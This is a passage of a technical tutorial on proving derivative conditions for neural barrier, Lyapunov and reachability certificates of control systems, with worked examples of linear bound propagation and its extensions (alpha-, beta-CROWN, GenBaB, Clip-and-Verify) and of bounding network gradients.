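# Certifying derivative conditions of neural safety functions by bounding their gradients

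## The derivative condition and what a proof of it requires

A safety certificate is a function of a system's state whose properties prove that the system stays out of danger. For a car, a drone or a pair of aircraft, the state is a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. The certificate turns that list into a single number, which is zero or more at states it marks as safe and negative at the rest. Good certificates are hard to write by hand except for simple systems, so researchers now often train a neural network to serve as one. Because training fits the network only at sampled states, a guarantee requires a proof after training that the network's output changes at an acceptable rate along the system's motion at every state of a region.

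### The rate of change along the motion

The state x is a list of n numbers, and u is the control input, such as a steering angle or a thrust. The state changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x, u), where f is the dynamics. If a fixed controller computes u from x, the dynamics depend only on x and can be written f(x). The learned function h maps each state to one number, and the safe set is all states with h(x) ≥ 0.

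As the system moves, the chain rule gives the rate at which h changes:

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) = (∂h/∂x₁) f₁ + … + (∂h/∂xₙ) fₙ

The gradient ∇h is the list of partial derivatives of h, and control theorists call its product with the dynamics the Lie derivative. This formula is useful because it doesn't involve trajectories. Safety is a claim about whole trajectories, so a direct check would have to reason over all of them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate replaces that check with a condition on one state at a time.

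### Three derivative conditions

A barrier function is a function h that satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −α h(x)  at every state with h(x) ≥ 0

for some constant α > 0. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh, but the linear one is common in practice.) The condition makes the safe set forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it from then on. The reason is short. Along a trajectory the condition reads dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, so the quantity e^(αt) h never falls, and therefore

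h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−αt) h(x(0)).

If h starts at 2, it can shrink no faster than an exponential decay from 2, which never reaches zero. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) gives the same comparison argument for the general form of the condition.

On the boundary, where h = 0, the right-hand side is zero and the condition becomes ∇h · f ≥ 0, so the motion must run along the boundary or back into the set. This result dates to a 1942 paper by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Others have since rediscovered it more than once, according to the history in Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), *Control Barrier Functions*.

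Nagumo's theorem, in this form, requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary of the safe set. For example, if the state is one-dimensional and h(x) = −x², the safe set is the single point x = 0. The gradient there is zero, so the condition holds for any dynamics, including dx/dt = 1, which carries the state out of the set immediately. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the main theorem on control barrier functions omitted this requirement, although the proof relied on it. Trajectories that start with h strictly positive are safe without this requirement, by the exponential bound.

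The term −αh on the right lets h fall inside the safe set at a rate of at most αh, a limit that shrinks to zero towards the boundary. If the right side were zero, h could never fall anywhere in the safe set. Every smaller set h ≥ c inside it would then be invariant too, and if h were a car's distance from the kerb, the car could never get closer to the kerb than it already is. Ames and colleagues call such conditions overly strong.

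If the choice of control is still open, the condition needs only the best allowed control at each state:

max over u in U of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)  at every state with h(x) ≥ 0

Here U is the set of allowed controls, and a function that meets the condition is a control barrier function. At run time, a safety filter can use it to correct another controller, changing that controller's output only as much as the inequality requires. The condition guarantees that a suitable control exists at each state, but not that a continuous controller can supply it. Hirsch and colleagues take the system dx/dt = u, where u may only be −1 or +1, with h = 1 − x². At every state one of the two controls pushes back towards the centre, so h meets the condition. But a controller that varies continuously with the state cannot jump between −1 and +1, so it must always output the same value, and either value drives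 the state out of the safe set. Obtaining a well-behaved controller therefore takes further assumptions, commonly including that U is convex.

The remaining condition concerns stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else in a region, and satisfies

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κ V(x)

for some κ > 0. By the same exponential argument V decays to zero along any trajectory that stays in the region, and the state goes to the equilibrium. The inequality points the other way, but that is only bookkeeping. Put h = c − V for a constant c. Then the set V ≤ c is the set h ≥ 0, and the condition becomes ∇h · f ≥ κ(c − h), a lower bound on the derivative of h like the other two. In practice the proof usually leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on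 a widely used verifier, settle for proving that every trajectory enters a small set around the equilibrium in finite time.

### Value functions from reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability constructs a certificate differently. It starts from a function l(x) that measures the current safety margin, typically the signed distance to the states the system must avoid. The value function, again written h(x), is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onwards, under the control that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. Some control keeps the system safe forever exactly when h(x) ≥ 0, so the states satisfying this condition form the largest safe set. In Wang and colleagues' race-track example, this set shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises, because a faster car needs more distance to stop or turn.

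Such a function fits the scheme without change. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that without disturbances the infinite-horizon value function satisfies max ∇h · f ≥ 0 wherever it has a gradient. Inside the safe set, this implies the control barrier condition for every α with slack of at least αh, so the slack can be zero only on the boundary, where h = 0. Value functions generally have kinks, where they have no gradient and this result does not apply.

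Over a finite horizon the value function also depends on time, and its rate of change along the motion gains a term:

dh/dt = ∂h/∂t + ∇ₓh · f

A safety function that depends on time does not need a new kind of condition, because time can be treated as one more state variable whose velocity is always 1. The network then has n + 1 inputs, its gradient has n + 1 entries, the dynamics are (1, f), and the rate of change is still gradient times dynamics. In DeepReach, a method that trains a network on the reachability equation, the extra input is the time remaining, which decreases as time passes, so the extra entry in the dynamics is −1. The barrier version adds a multiple of h. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) states it as ∂h/∂t + ∇ₓh · f + γh ≥ 0, with the worst disturbance in f. A guarantee from a finite-horizon function lasts only as long as the horizon.

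An exact value function would need no separate proof, because it has these properties by construction, but a trained network is never exact. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, point out that a network is guaranteed to match the true value function only if its error in the reachability equation is zero over the whole domain, which does not happen in practice. When the error raises the learned value above the true one, unsafe states pass as safe. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe two possible failures. The learned safe set may contain states that already violate the safety constraint, or states from which the system cannot avoid leaving the set. The second failure is common enough that Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural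 Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, build a training method around finding it.

### A running example

A small system is enough to test most of what follows. Take

f(x) = (x₂, −x₁ − x₂)  and  h(x) = 3 − ½(x₁² + x₂²).

This is a mass on a spring with friction, where x₁ is position and x₂ velocity. The safe set is a disc of radius √6, about 2.45. The gradient is (−x₁, −x₂), and so

∇h · f = −x₁x₂ + x₂(x₁ + x₂) = x₂².

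The terms in x₁x₂ cancel. What is left is never negative, so h is a barrier function for any α. (Physically, 3 − h is the energy of the mass, and friction can only drain it.)

When x₁ and x₂ are both between 0.5 and 1.5, h is between 0.75 and 2.75, so the whole square [0.5, 1.5]² belongs to the safe set. The derivative on this square is at least 0.25, and it reaches that minimum along the edge x₂ = 0.5.

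This example can be solved without a verifier. It uses a quadratic in place of a network so that the gradient is known exactly, and any precision a method loses is therefore lost in the steps after the gradient. The tightest correct lower bound is 0.25, so a bound of 0.3 would indicate a bug. Any positive bound proves that h rises everywhere in the square, but a negative bound does not.

### Why a million samples prove nothing about the states between them

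The obvious test is to evaluate ∇h · f at many states and look at the smallest value. In the running example, a grid with spacing 0.001 has about a million states, and all of them pass.

Suppose, however, that training had produced a slightly different function, h + δ sin(x₁/δ), with δ = 0.001/2π. It differs from h by at most 0.00016 and needs only one extra sine neuron. But the slope of the added term swings between −1 and +1, whatever δ is, so the derivative along the motion becomes x₂² + x₂ cos(x₁/δ). The cosine equals 1 at every grid state, so the derivative is at least 0.75 at all million samples. Halfway between neighbouring columns of the grid, the cosine is −1 and the derivative is x₂² − x₂, which falls to −0.25. The test therefore misses the strips between samples where the new function decreases.

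The example is contrived, and random samples would quickly expose the failure because the bad strips cover a good part of the square. Real failures can be much smaller. In ten dimensions, a bad region whose sides are a hundredth as long as the domain's fills 10⁻²⁰ of the volume, and a million random samples would have about one chance in 10¹⁴ of hitting it. Yang and colleagues report that, in practice, counterexamples become extremely sparse in high-dimensional spaces, while a proof requires that there be none. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, make the related point that a network's error in some areas may be far higher than any seen during training.

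Sampling is still useful for finding counterexamples with little computation and for supporting statistical claims. Givens and colleagues' correction for network error needs a bound on that error over the whole domain, and they state that finitely many samples give only a probabilistic estimate of that bound. Such an estimate limits how much of the domain can have error above the estimated bound, but it cannot rule out that a particular aircraft's trajectory passes through that part.

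### Sound bounds over boxes

A verifier can avoid sampling by bounding ∇h · f over whole sets of states at once. A box is the set of states that satisfy a lower and an upper limit in each coordinate, like the square above. For each box, the verifier computes a number L that is guaranteed to be at or below ∇h · f at every state in the box. If L is high enough, the condition holds throughout the box. Covering a region with boxes that each have a high enough L proves the condition for the whole region.

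Such a method is sound if it never reports a false condition as proved. A sound method may still fail to prove a true condition, because L can be well below the real minimum, so a low L is not by itself evidence that the condition fails. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe therefore returns one of three results: verified, falsified (with a state that violates the condition) or unknown.

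Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write the barrier condition in a form that suits this approach. At each state of the region, either h(x) < 0, and there is nothing to prove because the state lies outside the safe set, or the derivative inequality holds. A separate check covers the states that the designer has declared unsafe, where h must be negative. To settle all this on a box, a verifier needs bounds on four things:

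- The value h. An upper bound below zero disposes of the box at once, and a lower bound feeds the term αh.
- The gradient ∇h, each of its n entries. This is the difficult one for a network, since the gradient is itself a long product of weight matrices and activation slopes, all of which depend on the state.
- The dynamics f, including the effect of the control and of any disturbance.
- The product ∇h · f. Bounds on the two factors do not settle it, because a gradient entry may take its worst value at one state of the box and the matching velocity at another.

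Each of the four can be sound but loose, and the looseness accumulates. The running example gives the gradient and has linear dynamics, so almost all of a method's looseness there comes from the product.

### Exact solvers

An alternative is to give the condition directly to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula over real numbers true. For a barrier function, the formula is the negation of the condition, so the solver searches for a state x with h(x) ≥ 0 and ∇h · f < −αh. If no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere.

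No algorithm can decide every such question when the formula contains trigonometric or exponential terms. dReal, the most common solver in this field, handles these formulas by allowing a tolerance δ. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) sets out the theory. The solver reports either that the formula has no solution or that a version of it loosened by δ has one. A "no solution" answer is a proof for the exact formula, but a reported solution may be a false alarm. A "verified" result from dReal is therefore as sound as one from a bounding method. Solanki and colleagues use a solver of this kind to certify a learned reachability function with time as a network input, and find that the solver limits the size of the network in practice. dReal is also slower than bounding. On one benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues, it took 635 seconds,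 while linear bounds took under two.

Other exact methods depend on special structure. Sum-of-squares programming handles polynomial certificates and dynamics. Mixed-integer linear programming handles piecewise linear networks, such as those built from ReLU units, and Yang and colleagues use it to verify reachability value functions. But their systems evolve in discrete time, so the condition compares h at the next state with h at the current one and involves no gradient. Even without a gradient, one fairly small network for a four-dimensional system took more than two hours to verify.

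Vertovec and colleagues deliberately give up exactness by replacing every nonlinear piece of the condition with linear functions that lie below or above it, then checking the resulting linear inequality. If this inequality holds on a region, so does the original condition. If it fails, the original may still hold, so the method splits the region and checks the smaller parts, where the linear bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can check many regions in parallel, and Li and colleagues say SMT and mixed-integer solvers are poorly suited to exploiting this parallelism.

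## Linear bound propagation for a network's output

To check a derivative condition on a box, a verifier needs lower and upper bounds on the network's value h over that box. Linear bound propagation computes both. It works on any function built from simple operations, so it can also bound gradients, dynamics and the whole condition.

Most of the papers that developed linear bound propagation concern image classifiers, where the goal is to prove that no small change to the pixels changes the label. Image and control problems both require a lower bound on a network's output over a box. But an image box has thousands of dimensions and is tiny in each, while a control box has only a few dimensions and covers large ranges of position and speed. Speed-ups on images therefore may not carry over to control problems.

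### Computation graphs and linear relaxations

A computation graph breaks a function into elementary operations. Each node holds an input, a constant or the result of one operation, such as an addition or a ReLU, and each edge passes a value to the next operation. The edges never form a loop. Li and colleagues point out that a controller, the dynamics and a certificate can all be part of one graph, so a verifier can bound an expression that combines them.

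A linear relaxation of an operation g is a pair of linear functions that lie below and above g everywhere on a given range of inputs. For an operation with one input z between l and u, it has the form

s z + t ≤ g(z) ≤ S z + T  for all z in [l, u].

Linear bounds are exact for weight matrices and additions, which are already linear. All the looseness comes from the nonlinear operations and depends heavily on the width of the range [l, u].

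For ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0), there is often nothing to relax. If u ≤ 0 the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0 it is always z. Only a range that straddles zero makes the neuron "unstable", and then

s z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l)  for any s between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord between the two ends of the curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope s is free. (The papers call this slope α, but we use s because α appears in the barrier condition.) *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets s = 1 if u ≥ |l| and s = 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

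Tanh is convex below zero and concave above it. On a range entirely above zero, the chord is therefore a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. On a range entirely below zero, these roles swap. If the range straddles zero, CROWN draws the upper line through the left end of the curve and tangent to it at some d ≥ 0, which it finds by binary search. The lower line passes through the right end and is tangent to the curve at some d ≤ 0. If the tangent point would fall outside the range, the chord is a valid bound instead. The gap between the two lines depends heavily on the width of the range. On [0, 1], with the tangent at 0.5, they are never more than 0.1 apart, but on [−2, 2] they are 0.4 apart everywhere.

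Sine appears in the dynamics of almost any system that steers, and DeepReach networks use it as their activation. Bounding it takes more care because its curvature changes sign repeatedly. Within [−π, π] the rules resemble those for tanh. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends them to longer ranges. Its procedure uses the chord if it is a valid bound. Otherwise it shifts each end of the range by a multiple of 2π into a standard period and searches for the tangent that passes through that end. The two searches give an interval of valid tangent points, from which the verifier can choose.

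### The backward pass

Suppose the last hidden layer has pre-activations zᵢ, the values that go into the activation function σ, and the output is

h = Σ wᵢ σ(zᵢ) + b.

Linear bound propagation computes a lower bound on h that is linear in the state x, working backward from the network's output to its input.

A neuron with a positive weight makes h small when its activation is small, so the bound has to use that neuron's lower line. If the weight is negative, h is small when the activation is large, and the bound has to use the upper line. To write this in one formula, split each weight into wᵢ⁺ = max(wᵢ, 0) and wᵢ⁻ = min(wᵢ, 0), at least one of which is zero. Then

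h ≥ Σ (wᵢ⁺ sᵢ + wᵢ⁻ Sᵢ) zᵢ + Σ (wᵢ⁺ tᵢ + wᵢ⁻ Tᵢ) + b.

The right-hand side is linear in the zᵢ. These are in turn linear in the activations y of the layer before, z = W y + c, and substituting this expression is exact. The result has the same form as the formula for h at the start, with new weights on an earlier layer. The verifier splits the new weights by sign, substitutes the lines for that layer's activations, and continues until only the state is left:

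h(x) ≥ p · x + q  for every x in the box.

Minimising this over a box with limits lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ takes no solver, because each coordinate contributes separately. Where pᵢ is positive the worst xᵢ is the lower limit, and where pᵢ is negative it is the upper limit. The guaranteed lower bound is

L = Σ (pᵢ⁺ lᵢ + pᵢ⁻ uᵢ) + q.

An upper bound on h comes from the same pass with the upper and lower lines exchanged.

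In a general graph, one value may feed several operations, for example when a state variable enters both a network and the dynamics. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) handle this case with a software library called auto_LiRPA. The library waits until every operation that uses a node has passed back its coefficients, adds these coefficients up, and then processes the node. They prove that the resulting bound is sound. Adding the coefficients first can also tighten the bound, because contributions from different branches of the graph can cancel. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

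### Where the intermediate ranges come from

The lines for an activation depend on the range [l, u] of its pre-activation, so the verifier needs these ranges before the pass begins. In the first hidden layer, the pre-activations are linear in x, and their exact ranges follow from the box. For each neuron in the second layer, the verifier treats the pre-activation as the output and runs a backward pass from it. It then repeats this for each later layer in order.

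This is the tightest of the usual options, but it needs a separate backward pass for every neuron. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as O(m²n³), and they report about a minute on one CPU core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. Learned certificates are usually far smaller, but a proof may have to bound the network over millions of boxes. The auto_LiRPA library therefore also offers faster methods, which compute the intermediate ranges by interval arithmetic or by carrying linear bounds forward from the input, and use the backward pass only for the output.

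Ranges that take less computation to obtain are wider, and wider ranges give looser bounding lines. The looseness compounds with depth because loose lines in one layer widen the ranges in the next.

### A two-neuron network by hand

Take the network

h(x) = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.4,  with z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂,

on the box where x₁ and x₂ are both between −1 and 1. The true minimum of h is 0.4, for instance at x = (1, −1), where z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 3. The task is to prove that h is positive, which would place the whole box inside the safe set.

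Plain interval propagation computes ranges forward from the input. For an operation that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh, applying the operation to both ends of the input range gives the output range (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*). Here z₁ and z₂ each lie between −3 and 3, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 3, and h lies between 0 − 3 + 2.4 = −0.6 and 5.4.

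The lower limit of −0.6 does not determine the sign of h. h could equal −0.6 only if ReLU(z₁) = 0 and ReLU(z₂) = 3 at the same state, but z₂ reaches 3 only at (1, −1), where ReLU(z₁) is 1. Interval propagation misses this because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x.

The backward pass keeps this dependence. The z₁ neuron has weight +1 and gets its lower line, s z₁. The z₂ neuron has weight −1 and gets its upper line, which is ½(z₂ + 3) on this range. Therefore

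h ≥ s (2x₁ + x₂) − ½ (2x₁ − x₂ + 3) + 2.4 = (2s − 1) x₁ + (s + ½) x₂ + 0.9.

With s = ½, the terms in x₁ cancel and the bound is x₂ + 0.9, whose minimum over the box is −0.1. This is still not a proof, but it halves the gap to the true minimum, from 1 to 0.5. The cancellation tightens the bound because both neurons rise with x₁ and their effects on h largely offset each other.

### Alpha: optimised slopes

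The slope ½ was chosen for convenience. CROWN's area rule picks s = 1 here, which gives the lower bound x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.9. Its minimum is −1.6, which is worse than the result from interval propagation. With s = 0 the two methods tie at −0.6. Both methods are sound, so a verifier can always keep the better result. An older method called Fast-Lin always uses the chord's slope, u/(u − l), which is the best choice in this example. On large image classifiers, however, Zhang and colleagues certified perturbations 19 to 26 percent larger with the area rule than with Fast-Lin. Neither rule reliably picks the best slope, because each sets a neuron's line without accounting for how it combines with the others.

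*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead introduces alpha-CROWN, which treats the slopes as parameters and adjusts them by gradient ascent until the final bound stops rising. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time without risking a false proof. For tanh and sine, the points where the tangents touch the curve can be adjusted in the same way.

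The standard alternative at the time was a linear programming solver, which can use both of the ReLU's extreme lower lines, 0 and z, at once. With the same intermediate ranges, the best slopes give the same bound as the solver, −0.1 in the example. Alpha-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than the solver, because it can optimise the slopes that determine the intermediate ranges, while the linear program takes those ranges as fixed. It also runs well on graphics processors. On image benchmarks, Xu and colleagues measured a speed-up of around 30 times over a basic verifier built on linear programming, and up to 3 times over the best tools of the day.

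### Beta: multipliers for neuron splits

If the bound is still inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem into cases. For a ReLU network, it can split on a neuron: one case assumes z ≥ 0, where the ReLU equals z, and the other assumes z ≤ 0, where it equals 0. The neuron is linear in both cases and needs no relaxation. Once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron, nothing is left to relax. This makes it possible for a verifier to be complete, meaning that it always finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time. (A derivative condition contains other nonlinearities as well, so verifiers for it usually split the state space.)

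CROWN by itself can make the neuron linear, but it ignores the assumption that defines the case. Suppose the verifier splits on z₁ in the example. In the case z₁ ≥ 0,

h ≥ z₁ − ½ (z₂ + 3) + 2.4 = x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.9,

and the minimum over the box is −1.6, at (−1, −1). At that state z₁ is −3, so it doesn't belong to this case at all.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, repair this with a Lagrange multiplier. Since z₁ ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βz₁ with any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound stays valid:

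h ≥ x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.9 − β (2x₁ + x₂).

At β = ½ the right-hand side is x₂ + 0.9, and the minimum over the box rises from −1.6 to −0.1. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, adding βz₁ raises the bound from −0.6 to −0.1. In a deep network, the backward pass adds each split neuron's multiplier to its coefficient on reaching that neuron, and gradient ascent tunes the slopes and multipliers together. Optimising the multipliers also reveals many combinations of contradictory splits, which the verifier can drop. On image benchmarks, Wang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch-and-bound with linear programming.

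Splitting on z₁ does not improve the bound here, which was already −0.1 before the split. Splitting on z₂ completes the proof. If z₂ ≤ 0, then h = ReLU(z₁) + 2.4, which is at least 2.4. If z₂ ≥ 0, the slope s = 1 gives h ≥ z₁ − z₂ + 2.4 = 2x₂ + 2.4, which is at least 0.4, the exact minimum. Whether a split is worth the extra computation can therefore depend on which neuron is split.

### Recent additions: GenBaB and Clip-and-Verify

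Smooth activations make that choice harder because the verifier must also choose where to split. A ReLU splits naturally at zero, but tanh and sine stay curved on both sides of any point. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, precomputes a table of splitting points that minimise the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the split. To choose a neuron, it quickly estimates how much each split would help by recomputing only the lines the split would change, then using linear bounds saved from the initial pass to reach the input directly. The method also covers operations with several inputs, such as multiplication. On an image classifier with sine activations and four layers of 100 neurons, alpha-beta-CROWN without branching verified 4 of 100 hard cases, and GenBaB verified 60. Most of the gain came from the way GenBaB chooses neurons. A simpler heuristic with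 splits at the midpoint verified 9, the new heuristic raised this to 56, and the optimised splitting points added the last four. With layers of 500 neurons, GenBaB verified only 22.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses bounds that are too loose to prove a condition on a whole box to shrink the region left to check. In the worked example, the bound x₂ + 0.9 proves that h is positive only where x₂ > −0.9. This leaves the strip with x₂ between −1 and −0.9, a twentieth of the box. "Relaxed clipping" uses a closed formula to shrink the box to the smallest one that contains the unproved part. On the strip, z₁ lies between −3 and 1.1 and z₂ between −1.1 and 3, and a second backward pass with s = 3/4.1 gives a lower bound of about 0.13, which completes the proof without splitting the box. "Complete clipping" takes more computation and uses the linear inequality itself to tighten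 the ranges of individual neurons. On a benchmark of neural controllers with Lyapunov functions, it cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took longer. On a benchmark from computer systems, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time. The benefit is clearest on hard problems. For one Lyapunov condition on a planar quadrotor, the verifier reached a three-day limit without finishing when it used no clipping, and finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping.

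### The verifier's standing

All these methods are part of alpha-beta-CROWN. Its repository lists wins in every edition of VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural network verifiers, from 2021 to 2025. Boetius and colleagues name PyRAT and Marabou as the other top tools in recent editions.

The competition results are stronger evidence than the speed-ups above, which come from papers by the tool's own developers. They are still indirect evidence for certificates, since most of the benchmarks concern a network's output rather than its gradient. The benchmark of Lyapunov controllers is closer to the problem here. Alpha-beta-CROWN verified 40 of its instances and PyRAT verified 15, and none of the other tools in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues supported it.

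## Bounding the gradient of a smooth network

A tight bound on a network's output does not limit its slope. The altered function in the sampling example was almost equal to h everywhere, but its gradient differed from h's by as much as 1. The verifier therefore has to bound each entry of the gradient directly over the box.

With smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid or sine, the network's gradient exists at every state and varies continuously. ReLU networks need a different treatment because the slope of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1. Linear bound propagation can handle the gradient of a smooth network once it has linear relaxations for two operations that a plain feed-forward network does not contain: the derivative of the activation function and the product of two quantities that both change with the state.

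### Layer Jacobians

Take a network with two hidden layers:

z₁ = W₁ x + b₁,  z₂ = W₂ σ(z₁) + b₂,  h(x) = w · σ(z₂) + b.

Here z₁ and z₂ are whole layers of pre-activations, not single neurons as before. By the chain rule,

∇h(x) = wᵀ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,  with Dₖ = diag(σ′(zₖ)).

The diagonal matrix Dₖ = diag(σ′(zₖ)) contains the slopes of layer k's activations. Multiplying Wₖ on the left by Dₖ scales each row of weights by the slope of that row's neuron. The product DₖWₖ is the Jacobian of layer k, and the gradient of a deeper network has more of these factors.

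The weights are constants, so the gradient depends on the state x only through the slopes σ′. With one hidden layer, each gradient entry is a weighted sum of slopes, and σ′ is the only new nonlinearity. With two hidden layers, the entry for xⱼ is a sum over pairs of neurons, one from each layer, and each term is a constant times the product σ′(z₂ᵢ) σ′(z₁ₚ), in which both slopes vary with x.

Two layers of 64 neurons form 4,096 such pairs, but the verifier can avoid relaxing each one separately by multiplying from the left. The product wᵀD₂W₂ has 64 entries, each a weighted sum of second-layer slopes, so only 64 multiplications of varying quantities remain, one for each neuron in the first layer.

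### The gradient as extra nodes in the graph

Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, multiplies in this same order. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues uses this to turn the gradient into an ordinary computation graph. The verifier starts at the output, moves back through the graph and attaches a "gradient node" to each operation. For the network above, the new nodes compute

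a₂ = σ′(z₂) ∘ w,  g₁ = W₂ᵀ a₂,  a₁ = σ′(z₁) ∘ g₁,  ∇h = W₁ᵀ a₁,

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The extended graph contains the original network and these nodes together, and evaluating it yields the gradient. It consists only of elementary operations, so the verifier can bound its output in exactly the way it bounds h.

The user writes very little of this by hand. In the tutorial's Lyapunov example, the code evaluates the certificate V, the controller and the dynamics. It then calls the auto_LiRPA library's JacobianOP operator instead of the usual differentiation command, multiplies the result by the dynamics and adds up the entries. When the verifier starts computing bounds, the library replaces JacobianOP with the gradient nodes. The graph then outputs the derivative along the motion as well as V. If time is an input, as in DeepReach, the gradient also includes ∂h/∂t.

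The auto_LiRPA documentation lists this technique as bound propagation for higher-order computational graphs and credits it to a 2022 paper by Shi and colleagues. Programming-language researchers arrived at the same reduction. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation* (2022) reduces bounding derivatives, up to any chosen order, to bounding a straight-line program, a list of arithmetic steps without loops or branches. It proves the reduction sound, and the bounds can come from intervals or richer shapes.

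One advantage of a single graph is that it preserves the dependences between the network and its gradient. The pre-activations z₁ feed both σ, on the way to z₂, and σ′, in the gradient nodes. Opposite effects of z₁ along these two routes can therefore cancel, as they can for any shared node in the backward pass of Xu and colleagues.

The extra nodes also add computation. Relaxing a product requires the ranges of both factors, so the verifier must bound every entry of g₁ before it can relax a₁. In a network with many layers of equal size, this roughly doubles the number of backward passes for intermediate ranges, and the new passes run through a deeper graph.

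### Relaxing a bell-shaped derivative

The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), a symmetric bell curve that peaks at 1 when z = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides. Because sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), the derivative of the sigmoid is the same curve, a quarter as high and twice as wide, so one set of rules covers both.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, derive these rules as part of a method for training controllers together with Lyapunov functions. The rules depend on the curvature of the bell, which is concave between −c and c and convex outside that interval, where c is about 0.66 for tanh and about 1.32 for the sigmoid. Because the bell is symmetric, the rules only need to cover ranges [l, u] that reach at least as far to the right of zero as to the left.

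If the whole range lies between −c and c, the curve is concave on it, so the chord between its endpoints is the lower line, and a tangent at any point in the range, such as the midpoint, is an upper line.

If the range starts at or above c, the curve is convex there, so the chord bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below.

The remaining ranges contain c, so the curve is partly concave and partly convex. The lower line depends on d₁, the point where a line from the left end of the curve just touches the right tail. If u ≤ d₁, the chord stays below the curve and serves as the lower line. If u > d₁, the chord would pass above part of the tail, so the verifier instead uses a tangent at any point between d₁ and u.

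The upper line depends on d₂, the point near the peak where a line through the right end of the curve is tangent to it. If l ≥ d₂, the chord is the upper line. Otherwise, a tangent at any point between 0 and d₂ works. Li and colleagues suggest moving the tangent point as l changes, so that it is at the peak, where the tangent is horizontal, for a symmetric range and reaches d₂ when l = d₂.

Very wide ranges make the bounds loose. On [−3, 3] both lines are horizontal, at about 0.01 and 1, so the relaxation establishes only that the slope is positive and at most 1.

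### The derivative of tanh on [0, 1]

Without these rules, a verifier could still build a relaxation of 1 − tanh²(z) from the ones it already has for tanh and the square. Li and colleagues found the result overly conservative in practice.

On [0, 1] the curve falls from 1 to 0.420. The range contains c = 0.66, so the third case applies. The line from the left end touches the tail at d₁ ≈ 1.09, which is outside the range, and the chord is therefore the lower line:

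1 − tanh²(z) ≥ 1 − 0.58 z.

No valid lower line can be higher anywhere in the range, because this one meets the curve at both ends. The exact slope is tanh²(1) = 0.580026. The rounded line ends 0.00003 above the curve, so a verifier must round the slope up, for instance to 0.5801. For the upper line, d₂ is about 0.51, and the sliding rule puts the tangent point near 0.34 and gives 1.091 − 0.583z.

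Now compose the known relaxations. Put t = tanh(z), which lies between 0 and 0.762. A lower bound on 1 − t² needs an upper bound on t², and the chord gives t² ≤ 0.762t. That in turn needs an upper bound on t, and the tangent to tanh at z = 0.5 gives t ≤ 0.069 + 0.786z. Together,

1 − tanh²(z) ≥ 0.948 − 0.599 z.

At z = 0 this line is 0.05 below the curve, and at z = 1 it is 0.07 below. The composed upper line, again with the tangent at the midpoint, is 1.145 − 0.580z. The gap between the composed lines is therefore about 0.2 across the range, compared with 0.09 for the direct ones. Each step of the composition is reasonable by itself, but the gap is wider because the square's relaxation has to hold for every t between the two lines that bound t, including values that tanh never takes at that z.

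A different tangent to tanh would move the composed lower line but could never raise it above the chord. The direct relaxation also takes no longer to propagate, because it replaces two nonlinear nodes with one.

### From constant bounds to ∂-CROWN

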